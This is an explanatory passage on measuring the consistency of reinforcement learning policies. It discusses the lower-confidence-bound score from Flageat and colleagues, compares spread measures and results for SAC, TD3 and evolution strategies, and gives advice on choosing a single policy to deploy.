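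Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, study the variation between episodes of a single policy. Their example is a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast on 85 per cent of days and burns the eggs on the rest. Another robot cooks a decent breakfast every day and has the same average return. Most people would prefer the second robot, so they propose scoring a policy by a *lower confidence bound*:

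LCB = average return − α × spread

The user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. The measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between an episode's return and the policy's median return.

The experiments compared TD3, SAC and two versions of an evolution strategy, but did not include DDPG. An evolution strategy tries random changes to the weights and needs no critic. One version also rewarded consistency directly. Each algorithm was trained with ten seeds, and every policy ran for 256 episodes. The table gives results for Ant with random starting states. Each figure is an interquartile mean over the seeds, so the columns do not combine exactly.

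| Algorithm | Average return | Spread between episodes | LCB with α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 3,646 |
| Evolution strategy | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,627 |
| Evolution strategy, rewarded for consistency | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,865 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 2,394 |

SAC has the highest average return but falls to third place at α = 2,000. This weight is extreme, since it treats one point of spread as equal to 2,000 points of return. SAC would stay ahead of both evolution strategies until α reached well over 1,000. When the researchers added noise to the actions, SAC's spread rose to 119 while the evolution strategies stayed below 1, and an α of about 20 was enough to put both ahead of SAC.

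The median absolute deviation also does not reveal the first robot's inconsistency in the breakfast example. Suppose an excellent breakfast scores 100 and a burnt one 0, while the consistent robot always scores 85. Both robots average 85. More than half of the first robot's days score exactly 100, so its median absolute deviation is zero, and the two robots have the same LCB for every α. Flageat and colleagues also tried the standard deviation, which does distinguish the robots. It is about 36 for the first robot, which lowers its LCB to 49 at α = 1.

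The conditional value at risk, which Rahn and colleagues used to reject harmful updates, would also distinguish the two robots, because one averages 0 over the worst tenth of its days and the other averages 85. Chan and colleagues include this value among their proposed measures, both for the final scores of different training runs and for episodes of a fixed policy.

### Choosing one policy to deploy

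An engineer who needs a controller for one robot can train several policies and keep the best. The mean over seeds is the return to expect from a single run, so it matters most when there is only time for one. The interquartile mean describes the return of a typical run, which is more useful if the engineer can recognise and discard failed runs.

A performance profile on the engineer's own task helps the engineer decide how many runs to train. If 80 per cent of runs exceed the required score, three runs will include at least one good policy 99 per cent of the time. If only 22 per cent do, it takes about 12 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of getting one. Significance tests and intervals for the mean help in choosing the algorithm, but they do not show whether a particular policy is good.

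The LCB and the worst episodes describe the chosen policy if the tests resemble its real use. The engineer should calculate them from new episodes, because the policy that scored best in the first tests was probably somewhat lucky. *GEP-PG*'s measure of a run's best policy similarly averages 100 test episodes of that policy. Rare failures take longer to rule out, because even a policy that completes 256 new episodes without failing could have a true failure rate as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

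Once the engineer has saved a good policy's weights, the spread between seeds no longer affects that robot. It matters again if new motors or a new task require retraining, because the same program could produce a much worse policy.
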